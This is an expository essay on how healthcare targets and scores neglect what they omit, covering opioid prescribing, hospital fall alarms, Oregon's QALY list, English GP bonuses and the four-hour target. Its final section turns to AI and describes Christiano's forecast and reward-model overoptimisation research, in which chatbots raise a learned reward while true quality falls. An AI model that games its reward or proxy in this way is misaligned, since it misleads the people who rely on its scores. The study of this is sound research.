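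Another version of the charge is that Medicare gave hospitals a financial reason to prescribe opioids. It surveyed patients about their stay, including how well staff had controlled their pain, and the answers affected hospitals' payments, so hospitals would gain if more opioids led to better answers. In *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment*, Lee, Hu and Brummett (2017) found no correlation between the survey's pain measures and opioid prescribing after surgery in Michigan. They concluded that doctors could prescribe fewer opioids at first without harming patients' satisfaction or their hospital's income.

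This is good evidence that generous prescribing didn't improve scores. It is weaker evidence that the scores didn't encourage generous prescribing, because doctors who wrongly believed that more pills would please patients would still have prescribed them. The study also covered surgical patients in one state, long after the epidemic had begun. Pain scoring probably contributed to the epidemic, but there is stronger evidence that drug marketing was a major cause.

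### When prescribing volume became the target

As overdose deaths rose, officials and insurers turned to a different measure, the quantity of opioids that doctors prescribed. In 2016 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors treating chronic pain to avoid raising opioid doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams or more of morphine a day, or to justify such doses carefully. The guidance was voluntary and mainly for primary care, but some states, insurers and pharmacies turned it into fixed limits, and some doctors reduced the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years.

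The new target of fewer opioid prescriptions was easy to hit. American pharmacies dispensed about 255 million in 2012 and about 142 million in 2020. Over the same period, annual opioid overdose deaths roughly tripled, from about 23,000 to about 69,000. Illegally made fentanyl caused most of the increase, so it would be wrong to blame stricter prescribing, and deaths might have been even higher if prescribing had stayed at its peak. But the number of prescriptions was being watched as a guide to the number of deaths, and it had become a poor one.

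The patients whose doses fell may have been worse off. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli et al., 2021) examined the insurance records of 113,618 Americans on stable, fairly high opioid doses. After a dose reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years (such as 100 people followed for one year), compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. Mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, were more than twice as common, at 7.6 compared with 3.3.

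Doctors may have cut doses because a patient was already in trouble, in which case some of these crises would have happened anyway. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, Larochelle and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this problem by excluding patients with signs of opioid misuse and analysing insurance records as if they came from a trial. They estimated that 1.10% of patients would have an overdose or suicide event within 11 months if their doctors tapered the dose, and 0.96% if the dose stayed the same. This difference is much smaller, but it still doesn't suggest that cutting doses protected these patients.

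Here the measured quantity fell, and another harm to health may well have risen. The harm to autonomy is harder to measure, because insurance records don't show whether a patient agreed to the change. A target for prescribing volume counts a patient who chose to come off opioids with her doctor's help as the same success as one whose pharmacy won't fill a prescription that has let her work for ten years, though the first has gained some control over her life and the second has lost some. The target also leaves out pain, which hospitals had been under pressure to reduce a few years earlier. In 2019 the FDA warned doctors against sudden dose cuts, citing withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and in 2022 the CDC revised its guidance to discourage fixed limits.

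### Medicare's penalty for falls

Up to a million patients fall in American hospitals each year, according to *Alarm with care* (Turner, McNett and colleagues, 2023). A fall can break a hip or cause bleeding in the brain, so a hospital that ignored falls would neglect real suffering.

Medicare's payment rule came from a 2005 law that targeted a list of "reasonably" preventable conditions acquired in hospital (Wald, Richard and colleagues, 2012, *Chief nursing officers’ perspectives on Medicare’s hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*). Before the rule, Medicare could pay more for a patient who broke a hip on the ward, because her treatment cost more. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* puts the extra cost, which hospitals now bear, at about $3,500 to $14,000 per stay, depending on whether the injury is serious.

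A later programme added a broader penalty. Hospitals in the worst-performing quarter lose 1% of all their Medicare payments, so a hospital that receives $200 million a year from Medicare would lose $2 million. *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Implementation* explains that part of the score is an average of ten kinds of harm, including falls that break a hip. The score leaves out most other major fall injuries, such as skull fractures, so the programme measures falls badly even though they are one of the harms it targets.

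The payment rule doesn't seem to have achieved its purpose. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* reports that researchers have observed no reduction in falls with injury since 2008. But hospitals did change their behaviour. King (2020), in *Perceptions of Care Among Older Adults Identified as Fall Risk*, describes restricting patients' movement as a common strategy.

Someone who stays in bed is unlikely to fall that day, but she loses strength. Nicoli, Costa e Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults*, cite research in which older patients with acute illness averaged 17 hours a day lying down and 728 steps a day. The recommended minimum is 4,600 steps. Long periods of immobility can lead to muscle loss and mental decline, and some patients go from hospital to a nursing home because they can no longer manage alone. Immobility also makes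 later falls more likely, but a ward's fall count doesn't include falls after discharge, even when bed rest on the ward contributed to them.

Besides payment rules, illness itself keeps patients in bed, and Nicoli and colleagues also describe a hospital culture in which people regard bed rest as a natural part of a stay. There seems to be no good estimate of how much bed rest the Medicare rule added.

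### What patients and staff said about restriction

King interviewed 20 older patients whom staff at a large hospital in the American Midwest had identified as likely to fall. The patients said their movements were restricted, and some resisted. Many accepted the restriction passively, even though they thought lying still would harm them, and some described discharge as being freed. These patients lost some autonomy whether or not they protested, and a survey of distress alone might have missed that loss. Interviews with 20 people in one hospital can't establish how common this experience is, or how the same patients would have felt after a broken hip.

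Much of the restriction works through bed alarms. A typical alarm is a pressure pad on the bed or chair that alerts staff when a patient begins to get up, so that a nurse can arrive before the patient falls. Turner and colleagues report that at least 90% of American hospitals use alarms, and that in one audit 531 of 1,489 patients had one switched on. They also say that hospitals have relied more heavily on alarms and other unproven strategies since Medicare's payment policies took effect. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* that the custom of the ward, rather than the patient's own risk factors, predicted alarm use in the audit.

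For *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2025) spoke to 451 nurses, 82 other health workers such as physiotherapists, and 18 managers responsible for preventing falls in Australia. Many felt compelled to use alarms because they were short of staff and feared liability if a patient fell. Yet alarms also took up scarce staff time, and it distressed nurses to hear one when they were too busy to respond. US Medicare's payment rules don't apply to these hospitals, so they can't be the whole explanation. Fear of blame can turn a fall count into a target even without those penalties.

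In earlier interviews that Stephen and colleagues cite, some patients considered alarms annoying, offensive or restrictive, while others found them useful and took them as a sign of good care. A patient who asks for an alarm because she is afraid of falling is using it for her own purposes, so it is not an affront to her dignity. An alarm is objectionable when she is given one because the ward puts one on everybody, or because a nurse wants proof of having taken precautions.

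Nursing homes began giving up alarms earlier than hospitals did. At some homes, as many as 75% of residents had an alarm, according to Stephen and colleagues' 2026 review. Homes that cut back worried that staff had come to depend on alarms and were waiting for one to sound before attending to a resident. They wanted staff to learn each resident's needs and respond before she tried to stand, partly to protect her dignity. According to UC Davis' *De-Implementing Fall Prevention Alarms in Hospitals*, American regulators now treat alarms in nursing homes much like physical restraints, which means a home should use one only when it is medically necessary and should keep reassessing the need.

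### Whether bed alarms prevent falls

Trials suggest that bed alarms prevent few serious injuries, if any, so they may not justify the sleep and freedom that patients lose. In *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, Shorr and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 16 nursing units in an American hospital to either a programme that promoted alarms or usual care. Alarm use rose to about 64 days per 1,000 patient days in the programme units, compared with fewer than two in the usual-care units. The rates of falls and of injuries from falls did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither did the number of patients in physical restraints, so alarms didn't replace restraints. Shorr still thought that alarms might have a place within a well-developed fall prevention programme, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

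Haines, Stephen and colleagues combined the results of 11 randomised trials in *Systematic review and Meta-analysis of Mobilization Alarms to Prevent Falls in Hospitals*. The rate of falls was 7% lower with alarms, but the plausible range ran from 17% lower to 4% higher. For falls with injury, the best estimate was no difference. The 45 non-randomised studies were substantially more favourable to alarms, which may help explain why alarms remain popular. A ward that installs alarms after a month with unusually many falls will often have fewer the next month, even if the alarms have no effect.

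The poor results have practical causes. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who weren't already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. A patient determined to reach the toilet can get up and fall in much less time.

Pu and colleagues then tested what happens when hospitals take alarms away. They recruited 18 wards in Melbourne that used many alarms and had them switch, in a random order over ten months, to using few or none. They wanted to know whether this would cause an unacceptable increase in falls. To set the largest acceptable increase, a committee of managers and clinicians asked how many falls alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and other effects on patients, such as disturbed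 sleep. It settled on 2 falls per 1,000 bed days, or nearly two falls a month on a full ward of 30 beds.

Reducing alarms narrowly passed the test. The best estimate was an increase of 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper limit of the plausible range was just under the threshold of 2, so a stricter threshold would have changed the result. For eliminating alarms, the best estimate was an increase of 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial didn't settle whether complete removal is safe. The wards told to stop using alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly records, so the trial didn't test complete removal very cleanly either. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they didn't rate their sleep any better overall.

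An American trial has been testing how to persuade hospitals to use fewer fall prevention alarms. Under its 2023 protocol, by Turner and colleagues, 30 hospital units would receive either intensive or light coaching. The main outcome is the rate of alarm use, but the trial also tracks falls and injuries in case they rise. *Choosing Wisely*, a copy of the trial's registry record, gave 30 August 2026 as the completion date. While preparing the hospitals, the team asked staff what would help them stop using the alarms. In Turner, Al Taweel and colleagues (2026), *Selecting and tailoring implementation strategies for deimplementing fall prevention alarms*, staff rated two underused measures as highly important: employing mobility technicians, and replacing universal precautions with ones that suit each patient.

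The evidence on falls doesn't fit the mathematical model very well. In Theorem 1, a planner gives up autonomy because that raises the score. Hospitals gave up some of their patients' sleep and freedom of movement, but there is little sign that falls decreased. A planner that cared only about falls and knew the trial results would have dropped most alarms years ago. The alarms probably survived because they protected staff from blame, so this case is closer to Campbell's law than to an efficient trade of autonomy for safety.

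Some methods do seem to prevent falls. McLennan, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in hospitals*, reviewed 55 randomised trials and found that the effects of many interventions were uncertain, but that education tailored to the people receiving it probably reduces the rate of falls by about 27%. McLennan and colleagues also looked separately at programmes that suited the local setting, took account of each patient's needs and abilities, and involved patients or their families. Those programmes had a fall rate about 32% lower than usual care, while the others showed no clear effect. This comparison has low certainty because McLennan and colleagues grouped the trials after they had been run, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the result holds up, asking a patient how she wants to get to the toilet at night, and arranging help for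 when she goes, both respects her autonomy and makes her less likely to fall.

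## Do health-service formulas and targets always damage what they leave out?

A ward's count of patient falls covers one kind of harm, and many hospitals tried to lower it with unproven methods. Health services have also tried broader formulas, and targets that staff knew how to meet. Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost and benefit, and its list caused a public outcry. England paid family doctors by results and set a four-hour limit on emergency visits, and the limit probably saved lives.

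### Oregon's 1990 list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old who needed a bone marrow transplant, died without one, and the case shocked the state. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, replied that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*). The state decided to insure more people for fewer treatments. A Health Services Commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four members of the public would rank the treatments, and legislators would decide how far down the list the state could afford to pay.

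The commission drew up its first list in five steps:

1. It listed about 2,000 procedures, pairing treatments with conditions, such as surgery with appendicitis.
2. Doctors estimated how patients with each condition would fare with and without the treatment.
3. Interviewers telephoned Oregonians and asked them to rate health problems from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).
4. The commission used these ratings to value life with and without the treatment. It multiplied the difference by the number of years the benefit would last.
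5. It divided the treatment's cost by the result, and ranked treatments from the cheapest per unit of benefit to the most expensive.

A unit of benefit was therefore roughly a QALY. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992), written for the US Congress, describes the telephone survey. Interviewers completed 1,001 calls of 30 to 40 minutes each, covering six limits on daily life and 23 symptoms.

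The physician David Hadorn published some of the commission's figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth cost $38.10 and brought a benefit of 0.08 a year for four years, or about $119 per unit of benefit. Removing an inflamed appendix cost $5,744 and brought a benefit of 0.97 a year for 48 years, or about $123 per unit. Tooth caps therefore ranked six places above appendectomy, although many patients would die without that operation. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can also be fatal, ranked just below tooth caps.

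The commission soon abandoned the list and instead sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked by its own judgment of their importance. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Comfort care for the dying came seventh, and treatments that achieve little or nothing came last. Within each category the commission ranked treatments mainly by benefit, so cost hardly affected the order. Then it moved by hand any treatment that still seemed misplaced.

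### The urge to rescue and the quality of the data

Hadorn blamed the outcry on what ethicists call the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person in danger, almost whatever the cost. By the commission's figures, one appendix operation cost as much as capping about 150 teeth, and the caps would produce 48 units of benefit compared with 47 for the operation. Few people would let a patient die of a burst appendix to cap 150 teeth, even if they accepted every number in the calculation. If Hadorn was right, more accurate figures would not have made the method acceptable.

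Others thought the figures were the problem. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list, which was meant to rank treatments by value for money, with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation was −0.08, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

The scale behind the survey was crude. Oregon adapted it from one developed in California, which put toothache, a runny nose and any trouble with hearing in one category with one weight. On the Californian scale, wearing glasses took a tenth off the value of a person's health.

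If the data were this bad, the public's reaction to the list is weak evidence of how people would react to an accurate one. Better data would probably have moved appendix surgery close to the top, because it is cheap for an operation that saves a life. But with an accurate list, Oregon would still have refused to fund some expensive transplants with a modest chance of success so that it could pay for check-ups and antenatal care. That choice had already shocked people there in 1987, before anyone had drawn up a list. So the conflict Hadorn described is real, even if tooth caps are a poor example of it.

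It is less clear that the formula left out something it should have included. Kitzhaber could say that uninsured people were in danger too, and differed only in that no newspaper had printed their pictures. On that view, the urge to rescue is a bias that a formula usefully corrects. But people also value living in a state that will not abandon them in an emergency. Oregon's formula counted neither that sense of security, which a hedonist can treat as a benefit, nor the wrong done to someone who is abandoned, which a pluralist can add.

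### Why the federal government rejected the plan

Oregon needed federal permission to change Medicaid. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying the plan discriminated against disabled people. The commission had already replaced its first method, so the government was objecting to the version that used categories and adjustments by hand. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces the government's letter and legal analysis.

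A formula of this kind gives less credit for saving a life if the patient will be disabled afterwards. On the Californian scale, a person with paralysed legs who gets around in a wheelchair without help has a health value of 0.607 (1 − 0.333 for the paralysis − 0.060 for the wheelchair). Giving her 40 more years of life would count as about 24 units, compared with 40 for a patient who recovers completely.

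Sullivan's lawyers first attacked the telephone survey. Research had found that people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of people with one, and the commission had noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than others did. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. But by the state's own analysis, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one service by 161. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* concludes that measured benefit mattered little to the final order. That may be true of the list as a whole, since the categories largely determined the order, but it would not help a patient whose treatment fell below the funding line.

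The lawyers also objected to the commissioners' manual adjustments, because these favoured treatments that restored health and independence. The plan would have paid for liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol. The lawyers saw no medical reason for the difference, and the law treats alcoholism as a disability. They suggested that the state could instead ask for evidence that a patient had enough support to stay sober.

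These objections combine the two faults that the care home's owners had to tell apart. If healthy people misjudge life in a wheelchair, the survey measures the right thing badly, and Oregon could have improved it by asking wheelchair users. Their higher ratings might partly reflect adaptation to a hard life, but they might also show that the life is less hard than outsiders imagine. Even if everyone agreed on 0.607, though, the formula would still treat a disabled patient's survival as worth about three-fifths of another patient's. The objection to that is about equal standing, which is close to what Waldron means by dignity, and more accurate ratings would not answer it.

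Oregon's formula did omit something important, but the state never maximised the formula's score at anyone's expense. The commission dropped the first list before it was used to decide anyone's treatment. The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993, after Oregon had removed the survey values, and many people without insurance gained basic care. Perry and Hotze note that some observers credited this gain to a cigarette tax and managed care rather than to the list. The formula was still disputed in 2024, when an Oregon legislative committee backed a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking. Terdal, who had researched the subject for a federal disability council, wrote to thank the committee's members.

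### Bonuses for English family doctors

A stronger test of neglect came in 2004, when Britain began to link up to a quarter of family doctors' income to the quality of their care. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, rewarded practices for meeting 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. For example, a practice could earn points for measuring cholesterol in patients with heart disease, but not in patients with narrowed arteries in the legs. If the multitask model is right, doctors will neglect the second group.

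Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), tested this by following 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded indicators in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. Because care was already improving before the scheme began, they projected the 2000–2003 trend forward and compared it with the actual results.

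In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded indicators rose above their projected levels, some by more than 30 percentage points. The largest increases were mostly in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy to do, and some doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer. Unrewarded care stayed on trend overall. By the third year, 14 rewarded indicators were still above their projected levels, but unrewarded care had fallen below its own. Unrewarded tests and measurements were 5.6 percentage points below trend, with seven of the nine indicators significantly below. Four of the ten unrewarded prescribing indicators were also significantly below trend.

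This looks like mild neglect, since unrewarded care was still improving, but more slowly than before. The projected trend is also an uncertain guide to what would have happened without the scheme, because the government introduced the bonuses everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. Six of the rewarded indicators also fell below their projections, which neglect of unrewarded work can hardly explain. Some slowing was probably inevitable as practices approached 100%, but this is a weaker explanation for the unrewarded tests, which started with the lowest scores and had the most room to rise.

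*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) examined continuity of care, or how far patients could keep seeing their usual doctor, which is closer to trust. The study followed 42 practices, with measurements in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster after the bonuses began, but the improvement then slowed. By 2007 the unrewarded parts of care had declined for patients with asthma or heart disease. Continuity had been steady before 2004, but it dropped as soon as the scheme began and did not recover.

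Patients' ratings of how doctors treated them did not change significantly. Consultations may have been as courteous as before, but more of them were with someone the patient didn't know. Care-home residents experience a similar loss when the home moves carers around, even if every resident gets the same hours of care.

The clinical bonuses may not have caused the fall in continuity. Around the same time, the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and a patient who takes the first free appointment often gets a different doctor. Practices also gave more of the routine checks to nurses. Campbell's team had no unaffected practices to compare with, so they could show when continuity fell but not how much each change contributed.

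Two features of the scheme probably limited the damage. Practices earned no more points above an upper threshold, which most passed on most indicators in the first year, so they had nothing more to gain by taking time from other patients. Doctors could also exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, including those who refused treatment after hearing what it was for. In 2005–06 they excluded an average of 13% of patients from prescribing and treatment targets. A practice could abuse this rule by excluding difficult patients to improve its figures, but the rule also meant that doctors did not lose money when a patient refused treatment. The care planner has no such rule for the resident who refuses a stronger painkiller.

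### The four-hour target

In 2002, 23% of patients in English emergency departments spent more than four hours there. The government made a four-hour limit one of the targets it used to give hospitals published star ratings, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures showing that the share had fallen to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more patients were coming.

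Some of that improvement was false. Official records for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of survey respondents said they had. Patients may misremember or count from a different moment, but the gap is large. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, so the ambulances could not answer other calls. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while inspectors were measuring. To meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

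Researchers also found that an unusual number of patients left just before the four-hour mark. Staff could have been falsifying the times, but the deadline could equally have prompted doctors to make decisions about patients who would otherwise have waited five hours.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to estimate how the target affected patients' health. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute period to the next. The economists estimated that smooth pattern from patients who left well before or well after four hours. From the extra departures before the limit and the missing ones after it, they worked out how many patients had left early and by how much. They compared outcomes in the same way to estimate what would have happened to these patients without the target.

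The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Doctors ordered more treatment for them and admitted more of them to hospital, so the target did distort medical decisions. Yet 14% fewer of them died than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The researchers examined how the effect varied with the severity of patients' illness and the crowding of the hospital, and concluded that the shorter waits had done more to save lives than the extra admissions had.

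This is a large benefit from a blunt target, and false records alone could not have produced it. The estimate depends on the smooth pattern being right, and it covers only patients whose stay the limit changed. It can't show what happened to patients elsewhere in the hospital who lost nurses or beds to the emergency department. Because it measures deaths, it also can't show whether a patient who left the department at three hours and 55 minutes spent the night undressed in a corridor.

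### What happened at Stafford Hospital

Those gaps in the evidence matter because of what happened at Stafford Hospital while the same target was in force. In 2005 the board of Mid Staffordshire, the NHS organisation that ran the hospital, decided to apply for foundation status, which brings more independence. Bidgood (2013) explains in *NHS standards* that, to qualify, the organisation had to show that its finances were stable and that it met targets such as those for waiting times. It set out to save £10 million in a year, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts.

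Patients went without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet, and some lay in soiled sheets. One woman often had to wash faeces from her mother's hands. The nurse Helene Donnelly later testified that senior nurses in the emergency department expected staff to falsify waiting times so that patients did not appear to have exceeded four hours. BioEdge quotes Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries, as writing that "fundamental rights to dignity were not respected". According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for NHS finance staff, he partly blamed the failure on a focus on national waiting targets and money.

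The Independent reported in 2010 that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died over three years than expected. That range comes from comparing the hospital's deaths with a national average adjusted for the kinds of patients it treated. Francis's first inquiry warned that it was unsafe to infer from the range how many deaths were avoidable. The evidence of neglect comes from patients, relatives and staff, and doesn't depend on the estimate.

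Stafford and the mortality study are evidence about different things, so neither refutes the other. Every emergency department in England worked under the four-hour limit, and investigators went to Stafford because things had gone badly wrong there. The case therefore shows what can happen in a hospital under pressure, but not what usually happened. The mortality study estimates an average effect, which can be good even if a few hospitals did terrible harm.

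The target was also only one of several pressures at Stafford. A hospital that cuts nursing posts will struggle to feed and wash patients even if it has no waiting-time target for its emergency department. Kmietowicz (2013), in *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis*, reports that Francis described the chief executive as intent on foundation status, and better at appearing to deal with problems than at dealing with them. But the targets helped determine what the board could neglect without losing its application. The board would have found it much harder to cut the same posts if foundation status had depended on whether patients could reach their water.

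The damage went beyond dignity, since many of these patients were thirsty or in pain. The hospital's scores did not measure their dignity or most of their suffering.

### What made some targets safer

England's limits on waiting for planned operations worked much better than the events at Stafford might suggest. Official figures show that in March 2003 almost nobody on an English list had waited more than 12 months. The shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland and found that the targets had shortened waits without any apparent decline in the other aspects of care the researchers could measure.

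Long waits had troubled the NHS for decades, so hospitals could make large gains before they had to sacrifice much elsewhere. Similarly, the care home that started with severe pain and hunger gained slightly from a planner that ignored autonomy. NHS budgets were also growing quickly, so many hospitals could pay for extra operations without taking as much from other patients. Stafford, by contrast, was cutting staff while it tried to improve its standing. Because the long waits and the budget growth coincided, the English results can't show which mattered more, or whether the targets would have been as harmless with a frozen budget.

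More money helps less if the scored and unscored work compete for the same hours. An eye clinic at a large English hospital met a limit on waiting times for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which needed the same slots but were not covered by any target. Over two years 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood report that the true number was probably higher. In emergency care, by contrast, seeing a patient sooner is part of treating her well, so the score and her chance of survival could rise together.

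Ambulance services had a similar choice. Their target was to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and critics alleged that some services moved their depots from the countryside into towns to meet it. Many more people live within eight minutes of a town depot, so the move would raise the percentage while rural patients waited longer. A service could meet its target partly in this way without falsifying any records.

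Another safeguard is to check whether the reported figures are accurate. Investigators found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood point out that no one audited the figures systematically, and suggest that a government that wants good news may prefer not to check. Officials therefore could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

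Even a perfect audit of waiting times would not have protected the eye patients, since the clinic may have recorded every new appointment accurately. Bevan and Hood observe that when managers meet a target, officials can't tell from the figure whether all is well or whether the managers met it by neglecting what nobody measures. They wrote in 2006 that a hospital could hold the top rating, three stars, while one of its clinical services was scandalously poor.

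Somebody has to look outside the score to find that kind of harm. At the eye clinic, the evidence came from incident forms that recorded what had happened to individual patients. At Stafford, regional managers, the health department and local scrutiny committees all failed to notice that anything was systematically wrong. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) credits the discovery partly to another statistic, the hospital's death rates, but mostly to a group of patients and relatives who kept complaining until someone investigated.

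## Do AI systems trained on narrow scores neglect what the scores omit?

Patients and relatives at Stafford noticed and corrected what a score missed. In 2019 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, predicted that this would become harder as AI improved. His prediction appears in "You get what you measure", the first half of his forum post *What failure looks like*.

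Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" starts from the difference between persuading someone and helping him. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to learn by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the advice helped. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping her live a good life. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try very many strategies against any goal that gives quick feedback.

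Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to repair by reasoning, so people also make repairs by trial and error, and judge the results by something measurable. Police forces might then make people feel secure by suppressing complaints. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting richer.

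The post describes what failure would look like, but Christiano wrote in the comments that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to undo harms such as news feeds that manipulate readers into clicking. Crude measures have also produced useful things. Companies tune search engines largely to measurable behaviour, and the results have still made it much easier to find things out.

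The forecast depends on two claims that evidence can support or weaken. The first is that the gap between the measure and the goal grows as an AI system is trained harder to score well on the measure. The second is that people gradually lose the ability to close that gap.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

An early case gives some reason to think that this kind of neglect can be repaired. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses their own nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use algorithms to find the patients with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as an estimate of need.

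The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

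The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, although all were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. A woman who avoids doctors because she doesn't trust them costs the system very little, so the algorithm would have ranked her as healthy, and her distrust would have made her less likely to get help.

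When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced that excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. Doctors could also enrol patients who scored below the automatic threshold, but their decisions had made much less difference. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores.

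The fault was in the measure, as when nutrition is judged by body weight, so a better measure removed most of the bias. The algorithm only made predictions and didn't search for ways to raise a score, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when a system is trained hard to raise one. The repair also depended on unusual access. Most such algorithms are trade secrets, but these researchers had the data to see exactly what this one predicted.

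### When a learned reward keeps rising and quality falls

The clearest evidence about the pressure to score well comes from how companies train chatbots. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a second AI that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings.

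A reward model's predictions are a proxy for people's judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against them. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against these learned rewards, and graded its answers with the gold model. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

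They measured optimisation pressure by how far the language model's answers had moved from those it gave before training. Call this distance *d*, the square root of a statistical quantity known as the KL divergence. For training by trial and error, this formula describes the gain in gold score:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how soon errors in the learned reward overtake the gains. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gain is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, and falls to 0.8 by a distance of 10. Beyond about 12.2, the answers are worse than before training. The learned reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

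Neth points out the resemblance to the resource model, in which true value also rises and then falls as the planner raises its score. Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts were used as the measure of quality. The weaker models relied more on simple features, such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

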